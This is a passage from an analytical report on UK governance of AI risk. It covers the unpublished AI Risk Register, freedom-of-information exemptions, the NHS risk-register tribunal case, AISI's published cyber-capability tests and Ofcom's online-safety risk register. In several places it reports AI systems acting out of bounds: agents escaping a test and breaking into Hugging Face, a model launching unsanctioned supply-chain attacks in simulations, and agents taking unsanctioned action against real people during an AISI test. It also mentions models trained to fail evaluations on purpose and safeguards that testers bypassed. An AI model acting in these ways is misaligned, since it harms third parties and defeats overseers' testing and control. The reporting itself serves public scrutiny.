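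Either department could have inherited them. The Cabinet Office is the more likely owner because it already runs the National Risk Register and now has AISI, whose tests would inform many of the entries. But the white paper created the function to support regulators, which would put it with the business department. Narayan, now minister for AI, works across both departments. The toolkit does not settle the question either. It still placed the team in DSIT when it came out on 8 September, almost seven weeks after the announcement, but it also gets the team's name wrong, calling it the "Central AI Risk Toolkit Team".

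DSIT was responsible for the safeguards that applied across many risks, and somebody has to take over each of those jobs. If the register were published, outsiders could check that every entry still had an owner after the reorganisation.

### What a freedom of information request would meet

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to ask a public authority for information it holds. An authority that refuses must normally say within 20 working days which exemption it relies on. If the government refused a request for the AI Risk Register, it would therefore have to give a reason, which questions in Parliament have not made it do. The table lists the exemptions officials would be most likely to use.

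| Section of the Act | What it protects | How it might apply to the register |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Information that an authority already intends to publish | It fitted spring 2024, but needs an intention that still exists |
| 23 | Information from or about the intelligence agencies | Entries based on intelligence reports |
| 24 | National security | Gaps in defences and estimates of attackers' abilities |
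| 35 | The development of government policy | Options for new safeguards or laws |
| 36 | Frank advice and the conduct of public affairs | Blunt judgements about whether safeguards work |
| 43 | Commercial interests | Developers' test results and security weaknesses |

Section 23 is an absolute exemption, but under the others officials must also decide whether the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Section 36 also requires a senior "qualified person", usually a minister in a government department, to first give a reasonable opinion that disclosure would do harm. The right applies to information, not whole documents, so officials who can justify withholding one field of an entry must still consider releasing the rest.

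DSIT used several of these exemptions successfully in its last year. In November 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, rejected a complaint about DSIT's response to a request concerning the 2024 general election. DSIT had cited national security, according to ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), but it released more material during the investigation, including everything it had withheld under one part of the request. A month later, in ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the regulator let the department withhold material about ministers' meetings with Amazon under sections 36 and 43. Neither case concerned AI risks, so they are weak guides to how a request for the register would end, but they suggest that a persistent requester could get part of it.

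### The NHS risk register and the argument from frankness

Section 36 rests partly on the claim that officials write less candidly when they expect outsiders to read their work. A tribunal considered that claim in a dispute over National Health Service (NHS) risk registers. In 2010 Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, proposed a large reorganisation of the NHS in England. His officials kept a transition risk register, which listed what could go wrong while carrying out the reforms, and a strategic risk register for the department's wider work. John Healey, a Labour MP, asked for the transition register in November 2010. Nicholas Cecil, a journalist at London's *Evening Standard*, later asked for the strategic one.

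The Department of Health refused both requests under section 35, arguing that the registers were part of making policy. In November 2011 the Information Commissioner ordered it to release both, and the department appealed. The First-tier Tribunal decided the case, *Department of Health v Information Commissioner*, in March 2012 and gave its full reasons in April.

Lord O'Donnell, who had recently retired as head of the civil service, gave evidence for the department and warned that officials would become more guarded if they knew the public might read their registers. The tribunal accepted that ministers and officials need a private space to develop policy, but thought this need weakens once they have settled it and begun to carry it out. The transition register was largely about carrying out reforms ministers had already announced. The public also had an unusually strong interest in the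 reforms, because they were far-reaching and the coalition government had earlier promised to stop top-down reorganisations of the NHS.

The claim about frankness did not persuade the tribunal. The department had no solid evidence that earlier releases of similar documents had made officials less candid. The tribunal ordered it to release the transition register but allowed it to withhold the strategic one.

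Lansley blocked the release in May 2012 with a ministerial veto under section 53 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets a senior minister override an order to disclose. He argued that the case was exceptional and that officials would fill future registers with bland wording if this one were published. Parliament had passed his reforms in March without seeing the department's register of their risks.

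The veto also prevented researchers from testing Lansley's prediction, which may have been right. If the department had released the register, they could have compared it with later ones to see whether the wording became vaguer or the scores fell.

The tribunal was reasonable to demand evidence, but the lack of it supports disclosure less than it seems to, because softened wording is hard to detect. An official who tones down a sentence has no reason to admit it later, and readers never see the original. Civil servants had also been working under the Act since 2005, so some of the wording in the documents the tribunal considered may already have been softened.

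The case transfers only partly to AI. The NHS register listed dangers that the government was creating through its own policy, so every high score was a criticism of the minister. Most entries in an AI register concern products that private companies build and attacks that other people carry out. Officials can describe an AI-assisted attack on hospitals, and call it likely, without embarrassing the government. The pressure to soften would fall mainly on the entries for safeguards and gaps, where officials would have to write that their own department's measures do not work. The argument from frankness is therefore a fair reason for caution about those entries, but it does little to justify withholding the scenarios.

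Officials could also keep candid working notes and publish a separate version, as they do with the National Security Risk Assessment. This would let them be frank inside government, but they would be tempted to soften the public version instead. Outside readers would need some way to check that the two versions agreed, such as a parliamentary committee that could read both.

A minister who wanted to block release of the AI register today would have a weaker veto than Lansley did. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down the Attorney General's veto on releasing Prince Charles's letters to ministers. Lord Neuberger's leading judgment held that a minister could not override a court or tribunal merely because he disagreed with its conclusion. The government would probably have to persuade the tribunal to keep the register secret.

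### What outsiders cannot do while it is closed

Because the register is unpublished, regulated developers cannot check whether the government has understood their systems. DSIT said in 2024 that it would consider binding rules for the most capable AI systems if it found existing safeguards inadequate. Officials would naturally record that judgement in the register's assessment of gaps. If ministers used that entry to justify a new law, a developer could not show that it described an outdated model or overlooked a safeguard already in use. AISI's published findings cover some of what models can do, but not how likely or damaging officials think the resulting harm would be.

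Secrecy protects material that developers share voluntarily. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that supported the white paper's central function, proposed a pilot in which leading AI companies would give the government capability test results and data on computing use.

Keeping the register unpublished hurts exposed firms most where no regulator is clearly in charge. A bank can ask the financial regulators about AI risks in banking, but it has nobody obvious to ask about hazards that cross several sectors, which the register exists to record. In a fictional example from DSIT's 2024 paper, an accountancy firm called Count Your Pennies buys a recruitment tool from a company that built it on a foreign developer's model. The tool discriminates against applicants, and the law will commonly hold the accountancy firm liable, although it had the least chance of finding the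 fault. The firm could have learned from a published entry on biased models what to ask the seller before signing the contract.

Because the register is unpublished, Parliament cannot tell whether the government foresaw the incident of July 2026, when several of OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan about it (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). She asked what the government had concluded from the incident, whether the rules for reporting such events were adequate and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough, but she did not mention the register.

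If the government had published the register, she could have asked whether officials had listed this kind of escape before July, how likely they had thought it was, who owned the risk and whether they had since changed the score. MPs could also have compared its loss-of-control scenarios with the National Risk Register and asked why the government had scored the danger in one document but left it out of the other. A committee could put some of these questions to ministers in private, but the developers and firms affected would still not learn the answers.

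## Published government findings on dangerous AI capabilities

While the AI Risk Register stayed closed, other parts of the government published much of the evidence its entries would need. Since 2023 officials have released an assessment drawn from declassified intelligence, two forecasts of how AI will change cyber attacks, and test results for some of the most capable models. These publications name no risk owners and rarely give a numerical likelihood, so together they do not form a register. Unlike the register, however, they have been public long enough for firms and attackers to use them.

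### Intelligence assessments and cyber forecasts

In the week before it hosted the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the government published three linked papers on frontier AI. DSIT wrote the main one, a discussion paper on what such systems could do and what harm they might cause. The Government Office for Science contributed five scenarios for 2030, ranging from one in which AI disappoints to one in which highly capable systems behave unpredictably. It offered them as an aid to planning, not as forecasts.

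The third paper, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, drew on declassified intelligence, a kind of publication that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called highly unusual. The analysts judged that by 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, but that it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. They ranked digital risks such as fraud and cyber attacks as the most likely and the most damaging. The paper left out the underlying intelligence, so readers could not check its conclusions. The conclusions alone are usually enough for a bank's planner, but a developer facing a costly new duty would need to be able to check them.

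The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published two assessments of AI. *The Near-Term Impact of AI on the Cyber Threat* (January 2024) combines classified reporting with material from industry and universities. It sorts attackers into three groups by skill and grades in words how much uplift AI would give each group in different parts of an attack. A firm can use the grades to judge whether to worry more about amateurs or hostile states, but they contain nothing that would help an amateur carry out an attack.

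The second assessment, *Impact of AI on Cyber Threat from Now to 2027* (May 2025), was easier to act on, because a firm that took a month to install updates could see that it was too slow. The assessment reported that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use by attackers had shrunk to days, and projected that AI would shorten it further.

They also judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027, which means a chance of roughly 25–35% on the intelligence analysts' yardstick.

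### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023 and published its first overview of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), on 18 December 2025. The evaluations covered more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), and AISI combined the models' scores to show general trends. The table gives the main figures from DSIT's accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

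| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Result by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (2023) | About 50% |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | None completed | First one completed |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour | Below 5% (two years earlier) | Over 40% |
| Time testers needed to find a general way round a model's safeguards | Minutes | Several hours |

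The AI Security Institute found that models outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge, and helped non-experts do laboratory work they previously could not. It also found that models had improved at the skills needed to copy themselves to other computers, but only in simplified environments. The best models were good at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, but struggled with the later ones.

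DSIT warned that the findings were neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk. They measure what a model can do in a controlled test. The Trends Report therefore helps officials judge attackers' capability, but a likelihood score also depends on intent and vulnerability. No published document combines all three.

The most important omission is the models' names. DSIT disclosed that the safeguards on every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, and that protection varied between companies. A business choosing an AI supplier would want to know whose protection was weakest, and so would anyone planning to misuse a model. Withholding the names protects the public and spares the weakest company embarrassment, but outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration influenced the decision.

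One of the headline figures went out of date within weeks. AISI had estimated that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling every eight months. It measures length by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's later account, in which the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. If the length doubles every d months, it grows over a year by a factor of:

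growth in one year = 2^(12/d)

A doubling time of 8 months means growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and one of 4.7 months means a factor of about 5.9. A security chief who planned on the December figure of 8 months would have prepared for about half the growth that AISI's estimate implied two months later. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded the faster trend, and AISI could not say whether this was a single jump or a new pace.

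AISI published these corrections in blog posts within months, whereas 18 months passed between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the National Risk Register. A public AI entry updated that slowly could be badly wrong for most of the time between editions, which would be worse for some readers than having no figure.

### Tests of named models in 2026

AISI published fuller results when it tested individual models. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and released it only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The simpler kind requires a model to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

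The harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Because AISI published the number of attempts, readers can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, which runs from about 7% to 65%.

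AISI acknowledged that the simulated network had no defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also failed a second simulation, of industrial control systems, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether well-defended ones were at risk. It named the rival models and gave their scores, but it described only the first and last stages of the attack and referred specialists to a separate paper on the network's design.

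This level of detail helps readers correct ministers. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reports that Narayan first said the model had completed AISI's cyber range in full, and later explained that he meant a simulated corporate network. *AI cyber threats*, the April letter to businesses from Kendall and Jarvis (2026), states that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months". AISI's measure covers the length of tasks in what it calls a "narrow cyber suite", according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. Anyone who read AISI's posts could see that the ministers had applied a finding about one skill to frontier capabilities in general.

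In September the AI Security Institute published a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would launch attacks nobody had told it to. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise a supplier to reach its customers, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is evidence about loss of control, which the AI Risk Register also covers.

The most recent findings came out on 1 December 2026. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI had expected to use the test for several months.

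Again, the tests had no human defenders, and the models lacked the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting an attack. AISI said the models had carried out "original and experimental security research" on their own, a description that gives the type of behaviour but not the method. It called the results a floor and said the models' abilities probably exceeded what it had shared. That could mean that AISI had withheld some findings or only that its tests had not reached the models' limits, a difference that would matter to a security chief.

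The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also reported a failure of its own, in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test of seven models over 122 runs. It published an account of the incident with a technical report, and in October an analysis of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had behaved as it did. AISI seems to be an exception to the government's argument in the NHS case that publication makes officials less frank, though it is a research body with a reputation for openness to protect, and nobody outside can compare its public account with its internal one.

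### What AISI holds back

AISI said in *Our Approach to Evaluations* (February 2024) that it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It would publish only some of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. A developer that had seen the questions could train a model to pass them, or to fail them on purpose and appear harmless. Publishing a company's secrets could help its competitors, and some results could help an attacker.

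AISI has not been consistent about naming the models it tests. Its first technical results, in May 2024, identified five models only by colours. Later that year it published reports on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, tested jointly with its American counterpart. The Trends Report did not name models, but the 2026 cyber evaluations do, and they show competing companies' models on the same chart. AISI therefore has no fixed rule against naming models. It tends to name them when it reports their capabilities, but is more reluctant to say whose safeguards failed.

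AISI's list of publications up to 26 October 2026 includes cyber security results for several named models from that year, but none of its 2026 titles announces a named model's results in biology or chemistry. One likely reason is that firms can act on a cyber finding by repairing software or disconnecting old machines, while a bank or a water company could do little with a score for biological knowledge. The possible harm from publishing biological or chemical results is also worse, so the case for publishing them is weaker.

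Leaving out details may also protect less than it used to. In October 2026 AISI reported tests of whether AI coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information, and discussed what this means for schemes that restrict access to such tools. If an agent can rebuild a tool from a short description, publishing the description instead of the tool is no longer safe. Officials writing a public summary of a hazard would have to consider what an AI system, as well as a person, could work out from it.

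### What banks and other businesses received

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 15 April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis published their open letter telling businesses of every size that AISI had found the model substantially more capable at cyber offence than any other it had tested. They asked boards to discuss cyber security regularly, obtain Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security certificate, and sign up for the NCSC's free warnings of attacks. They said they would recommend the same steps against ordinary attacks.

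The finding therefore made the advice more urgent without changing its content. That can help a security manager who has asked for money for years and can now show the board a government test result. But a firm that had already taken the recommended steps got little from the letter, and a hospital or water company could not learn from it which of its systems to fix first.

Banks received more because their regulators turned the findings into instructions. In May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. It covered the role of senior managers, fixing software flaws, supplier risks, and recovery after an attack. That month the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a forum of banks and authorities, brought firms together with the NCSC and AISI. In June it published guidance that the NCSC helped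 write.

The guidance is labelled TLP:CLEAR under the Traffic Light Protocol, which security specialists use to mark how widely a document may be shared. CLEAR means that anyone may share it. Officials and banks could talk in private and then publish what was safe, so small firms that were not in the meeting could still read the advice. The private meeting was, in effect, a restricted version of the analysis.

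The Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, wanted to know whether this was enough. The Independent's *UK financial system 'may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents'* reports that the committee had warned in January that firms had little practical clarity on how existing rules applied to AI. On 25 June its chair, Dame Meg Hillier, wrote about frontier AI to the Bank, the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). The NCSC replied on 16 July, and the committee published the exchange on 2 September. The NCSC was therefore answering MPs publicly about frontier AI while ministers answered similar questions without mentioning their own register.

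The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, gave the fullest public account in his reply to Hillier on 9 July. Bailey (2026) cited AISI's results, then gave three reasons they might overstate the immediate danger: success in a simulation does not show that a model can reliably attack well-defended targets, the best models were expensive to run at scale, and their makers restricted access to them. He added that firms could not count on these limits lasting.

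Bailey also described a danger that a list of attack scenarios would miss. AI tools find so many software flaws that banks and their suppliers will have to install repairs much faster and more often. Rushed repairs cause errors and outages, so the financial system could suffer serious disruption even if no criminal used the models. Banks can prepare for this by hiring and rehearsing, and the warning does not help attackers. The Bank had worked from three scenarios, which differed in how quickly firms fix flaws, how the technology improves and how soon criminals obtain it. His letter gives no likelihood for any of the scenarios, and its advice does not depend on how likely they are.

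Bailey said that information about individual banks' preparedness was supervisory and that he could describe it only in aggregate. Officials treat attacks on infrastructure the same way in the National Risk Register. The drawback is also the same, since a bank cannot tell whether its main supplier or closest trading partner is the weak point.

Cyprus Mail's *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Harriet Rees, a banker and Treasury-appointed AI adviser, as saying that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access to Mythos, mainly the local arms of American lenders. The other banks knew from AISI's published findings that the model could find weaknesses in networks, but they could not use it to check their own.

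AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models may have been the most useful publication for planning. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so its developer cannot control later use. AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A firm can treat this gap as a rough estimate of how long after a warning about a restricted model criminals will be able to run something similar on their own computers. AISI cautioned that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by closed models.

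It is unknown how many firms acted on any of this. After the December test, the NCSC again urged organisations to act at once. It said that cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date and told firms to disconnect any system that did not need to be on the internet. Peter Haigh, one of its senior technology officials, said that only the urgency of the advice was new. He had to repeat the basics eight months after the open letter, which suggests that many firms had not followed it.

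Attackers gained little they could use directly. They learned which models were strongest, but the developers advertise that themselves. By May, for example, Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. The December findings carried more risk, because GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on general sale two weeks earlier and criminals could see from the reported cost of $50 that an attempt is cheap. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has tighter safeguards. The disclosure's value to attackers therefore depends on how well those safeguards hold, and AISI has found some form of bypass in every system covered by its Trends Report.

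### Access that depends on companies and on Washington

AISI can publish findings only on what it can test, and it relies on voluntary agreements because it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on the goodwill of the leading laboratories. A company that dislikes what AISI publishes can decline to share its next model, so AISI has a reason to be cautious about what it publishes even where no agreement requires it. Nobody has produced evidence that AISI has suppressed a finding for this reason, and the candour of the 2026 evaluations is some evidence that it has not.

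Under this arrangement, outsiders still cannot settle some disputes. In a House of Lords debate on AI and national security, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models before their launch and that the company had released them anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models and said that officials had advised companies and regulators. Only Anthropic and AISI could know whether the company had fixed the faults or judged them minor.

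On 12 June 2026, the American government barred anyone who was not a US national from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the ban less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that the episode unsettled other countries' testing bodies. At a meeting in Seoul, their delegates asked to see relevant American information before Washington took such steps again.

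In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in testing in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but noted that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI had little choice about disclosing the gap publicly once newspapers had reported it, but the letter gave MPs something specific to ask about.

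The explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Politico relied on unnamed sources, but a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The American government had also declined to publish the security framework it applies to frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), so British officials could not explain the terms of the review to the public.

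On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, as The Indian Express observed, so it was unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

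The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British policy on frontier AI, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models. The committee observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or the disclosure of incidents. In September its chair, Liam Byrne, had complained in Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that AISI had left a July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months.

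A legal power would help less than it first appears. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a British statute cannot make a company disobey its own government. The power could also reduce what AISI publishes, because laws that let officials demand a company's information usually limit what they may disclose. Its main advantage would be to stop developers from responding to unwelcome findings by withholding their next model.

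Since October AISI has at least kept its access to OpenAI's models, and it plans to run the Zero Energy test on other companies' systems. It needs no permission to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. In July AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. If access to closed models lapses again, the government's published findings will be most complete for models some months behind the most dangerous ones.

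## Ofcom's published Register of Risks for online platforms

Companies have no duty to act on what the AI Security Institute publishes. But Parliament has required Ofcom, the communications regulator, to publish an analysis of the dangers on online platforms, and has required the platforms to take it into account. Ofcom has since checked how well some of them did so. Nobody seems to have made a similar check for the National Risk Register.

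### How the Act gives the analysis legal force

Under section 98 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom must assess the risks that illegal content poses to people in the UK, and the risks to children from content that is legal but harmful to them. It must publish its findings in a register of risks, and then publish much shorter risk profiles, which link the characteristics of a service, such as its features, users and business model, to the harms they make more likely.

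Section 9 of the Act requires each provider of a user-to-user service, on which users share content with each other, to assess the risk of illegal content on that service and take account of the profile for services of its kind. Section 26 requires the same of search engines. Sections 11 and 28 create similar duties for services that children are likely to use. Section 23 requires providers of user-to-user services to keep records of their assessments, and section 41 requires Ofcom to issue codes of practice with recommended safety measures. A provider that adopts those measures is treated as complying with the related duties.

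The duty covers only the profile, so a small company can comply without opening the longer register. Both documents are public, unlike the secret requirements that bind nuclear sites.

Ofcom published the register and profiles for illegal content on 16 December 2024. Every service in scope had until 16 March 2025 to complete its first assessment, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act* (2024). The children's register followed in April 2025. Providers had to finish their assessments of risks to children by 24 July, and the duties to protect children took effect the next day.

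### Grooming, from evidence to recommended measure

The main document, Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), sorts more than 130 offences into 17 kinds of harm. One of them is grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them. Ofcom reports that almost a fifth of children have experienced sexual solicitation from adults they chatted with online. It also cites the children's charity NSPCC, which found that police recorded more than 7,000 offences of sexual communication with a child in 2023/24, up 89% since the offence came into force in 2017/18. The crime is common, though some of that rise may reflect better reporting.

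Ofcom then identifies the features of a service that make the harm more likely. One is the network recommender system, which suggests people a user might want to connect with. If an offender tries to connect with several children, the system may then suggest him to other children, so he doesn't have to search for them.

The risk profile reduces this evidence to one row of a table. A provider answers yes-or-no questions about its service, and if the service recommends connections, the provider finds a row that names grooming. Its staff need to know what their product does but not how groomers behave. Ofcom considered writing a separate profile for each harm but rejected the idea because firms would have had to know in advance which harms applied to them.

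The provider still has to decide how serious the risk is on its own service, since Ofcom's profile does not set the risk level. It gives grooming a level by estimating likelihood and impact from its own evidence, such as how many children use the service and how well its existing protections work. Some measures in the codes apply only above a certain level, so a company can save money by rating itself low.

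To counter grooming, the codes recommend that services keep children out of lists of suggested connections and stop strangers from sending them direct messages by default. *TikTok and YouTube 'not making websites safer for children'* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Snapchat agreed in May 2026 to stop adult strangers from contacting children by default and to stop encouraging children to befriend strangers. These changes closely match the recommendation, but they came more than a year after the first assessments were due and followed direct pressure from Ofcom, so the published analysis alone did not produce them.

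### What Ofcom left out

Ofcom describes criminal behaviour quite openly. It explains that groomers often find children on social media and then move the conversation to private, probably encrypted, messaging services where they expect less moderation. It reports that terrorists use large services to spread propaganda and small ones to recruit, plan and raise money. It also says that small services may have fewer resources for moderation and so give offenders more protection. This is close to publishing a gap in the country's defences, but Ofcom does not list the services that have this weakness.

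The register's introduction and methodology contain no rule for removing details that could instruct offenders. Ofcom seems to have avoided the problem by choosing which details to include. It mentions that offenders share guides to grooming and that early chatbots gave instructions for making explosives, without repeating the instructions. Platforms have no use for them, since they need to know which features criminals misuse. Ofcom comes closest to discussing an information hazard in a footnote warning that bad actors can manipulate recommender systems more easily "if granular details of the design are made publicly available". The warning concerns what platforms disclose, and Ofcom does not apply it to its own register.

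Ofcom left some examples of harm from generative AI out of its detailed analysis because of the "limited evidence of this emerging technology", and said it expected to learn more. It also had little evidence on extreme pornography, illegal weapons and people smuggling, partly because law and ethics limit what researchers can study. Readers therefore cannot treat a thin chapter as a sign that Ofcom is hiding something.

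When a company asked for confidentiality during the consultation, Ofcom replaced its name or the sensitive passage with a blank mark, but often still printed the argument. For example, one unnamed provider objected that the profile treated file-sharing services as risky without considering how well they moderate content. Ofcom published the objection alongside similar ones and answered them. Readers can judge the reasoning, but they cannot tell whether the company had a special interest in it.

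In June 2025, a requester asked for everything that the National Police Chiefs' Council and two adult-services websites, Vivastreet and Adultwork, had sent Ofcom while it was writing the guidance. Ofcom held nothing relevant from the police body or Adultwork. It pointed to Vivastreet's published response and refused to release anything more from the company (*Freedom of Information request*, 2025). Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 bars Ofcom from disclosing information about a business that it obtained by using its powers, unless the business consents or another legal exception applies. That bar triggers the exemption in section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act, which Ofcom noted "is not subject to a public interest test".

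Most of the exemptions that officials could use for the AI Risk Register do require them to weigh the public interest. A law like section 393 would better assure AI developers that the government could publish its analysis without exposing their test results. But outsiders could not check whether officials had interpreted those results correctly, just as nobody outside Ofcom can compare its conclusions about adult websites with what Vivastreet told it in private.

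### What the consultation changed

Ofcom published a draft of the register in November 2023 and received 199 consultation responses. Microsoft called the profiles clear and actionable, Meta considered them a useful starting point, and LinkedIn and the dating company Match Group were also favourable. Companies have reason to be polite to a new regulator, so the corrections are better evidence than this praise that publication helped.

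Ofcom made hundreds of changes to the draft. Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, argued that it gave too little attention to age, given how vulnerable some young people are to radicalisation, and Ofcom added age as a risk factor. The Scottish Government and an anti-trafficking alliance objected that Ofcom had combined human trafficking, a crime against a person, with unlawful immigration, an offence against the state, and Ofcom separated them. The Financial Conduct Authority and the banking body UK Finance wanted the profiles to link fraud to more features. Ofcom linked it to four more, including hyperlinks and user groups, but declined to link it to livestreaming because it had not seen enough evidence.

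Several companies said that the profiles would make harmless services look dangerous. Reddit complained of a "guilty until proven innocent" approach that ignored its volunteer moderators. Google wanted a feature to count only if enough people used it. The games industry body Ukie pointed out that video games accounted for 0.00025% of the reports of child abuse material or grooming received by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Ofcom kept games in the profile, replying that victims greatly under-report grooming, that some companies report better than others, and that many games let children connect with strangers.

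Ukie may still be right that games are much safer than social media. But a games company that has to do the paperwork can see why and produce better figures next time, which AI developers cannot do while the AI Risk Register remains unpublished.

### How platforms used it

Ofcom has the power to demand platforms' risk assessment records, and in 2025 it obtained 104 of them. It published its findings that December in *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025). According to Mondaq's *New Year New Risk Assessment*, 72 of the records were assessments of illegal content and 32 were of harm to children, and together they ran to more than 10,000 pages. Almost all the providers submitted their records on time, and many of the records were of high quality.

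Most providers had identified the risk factors that Ofcom expected from the profiles, but few had used them to examine how their own design choices created risk. For example, many noted that they offered encrypted messaging but did not investigate how it might raise the risk of particular crimes before choosing a risk level. Many records did not show that the provider had assessed each of the 17 kinds of illegal content separately. Ofcom asked 11 providers to revisit their records and 5 to reconsider their risk levels.

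Campaigners were harsher. *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025), from the suicide prevention charity Molly Rose Foundation, concluded from the same review that many platforms had "palpably failed" to assess their risks rigorously. It noted that two-thirds had not named a person responsible for the quality of the assessment, and that one major platform had rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed.

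Both accounts can be true. Firms seem to have learned from the profiles where to look for risks, but many did no more than confirm that a feature existed. It is hard to say how many would have found the same risk factors unaided, because no comparable group of platforms did assessments without a published profile.

The sample was not typical either. The law firm Wiggin understands that Ofcom chose providers with some of the largest audiences or highest risks in their sectors. Ofcom's online safety director noted in *Making life safer online* (Griffiths, 2026) that the Act covers more than 100,000 services, so even if every record came from a different service, the review reached only about 0.1% of them. Large platforms have compliance departments, but little is known about how small services, such as a hobby forum run by two volunteers, used their risk profiles.

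### Enforcement and results so far

Ofcom took enforcement action against two providers after reviewing their assessments, which is a small part of its work. In the Act's first 18 months it investigated more than 100 platforms and fined 10 providers more than £6 million in total, according to Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites*. The total covers every kind of breach. According to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*, one of the larger fines was £1 million against the company AVS for age checks that children could easily get round, and AVS had to pay another £50,000 for not answering a request for information.

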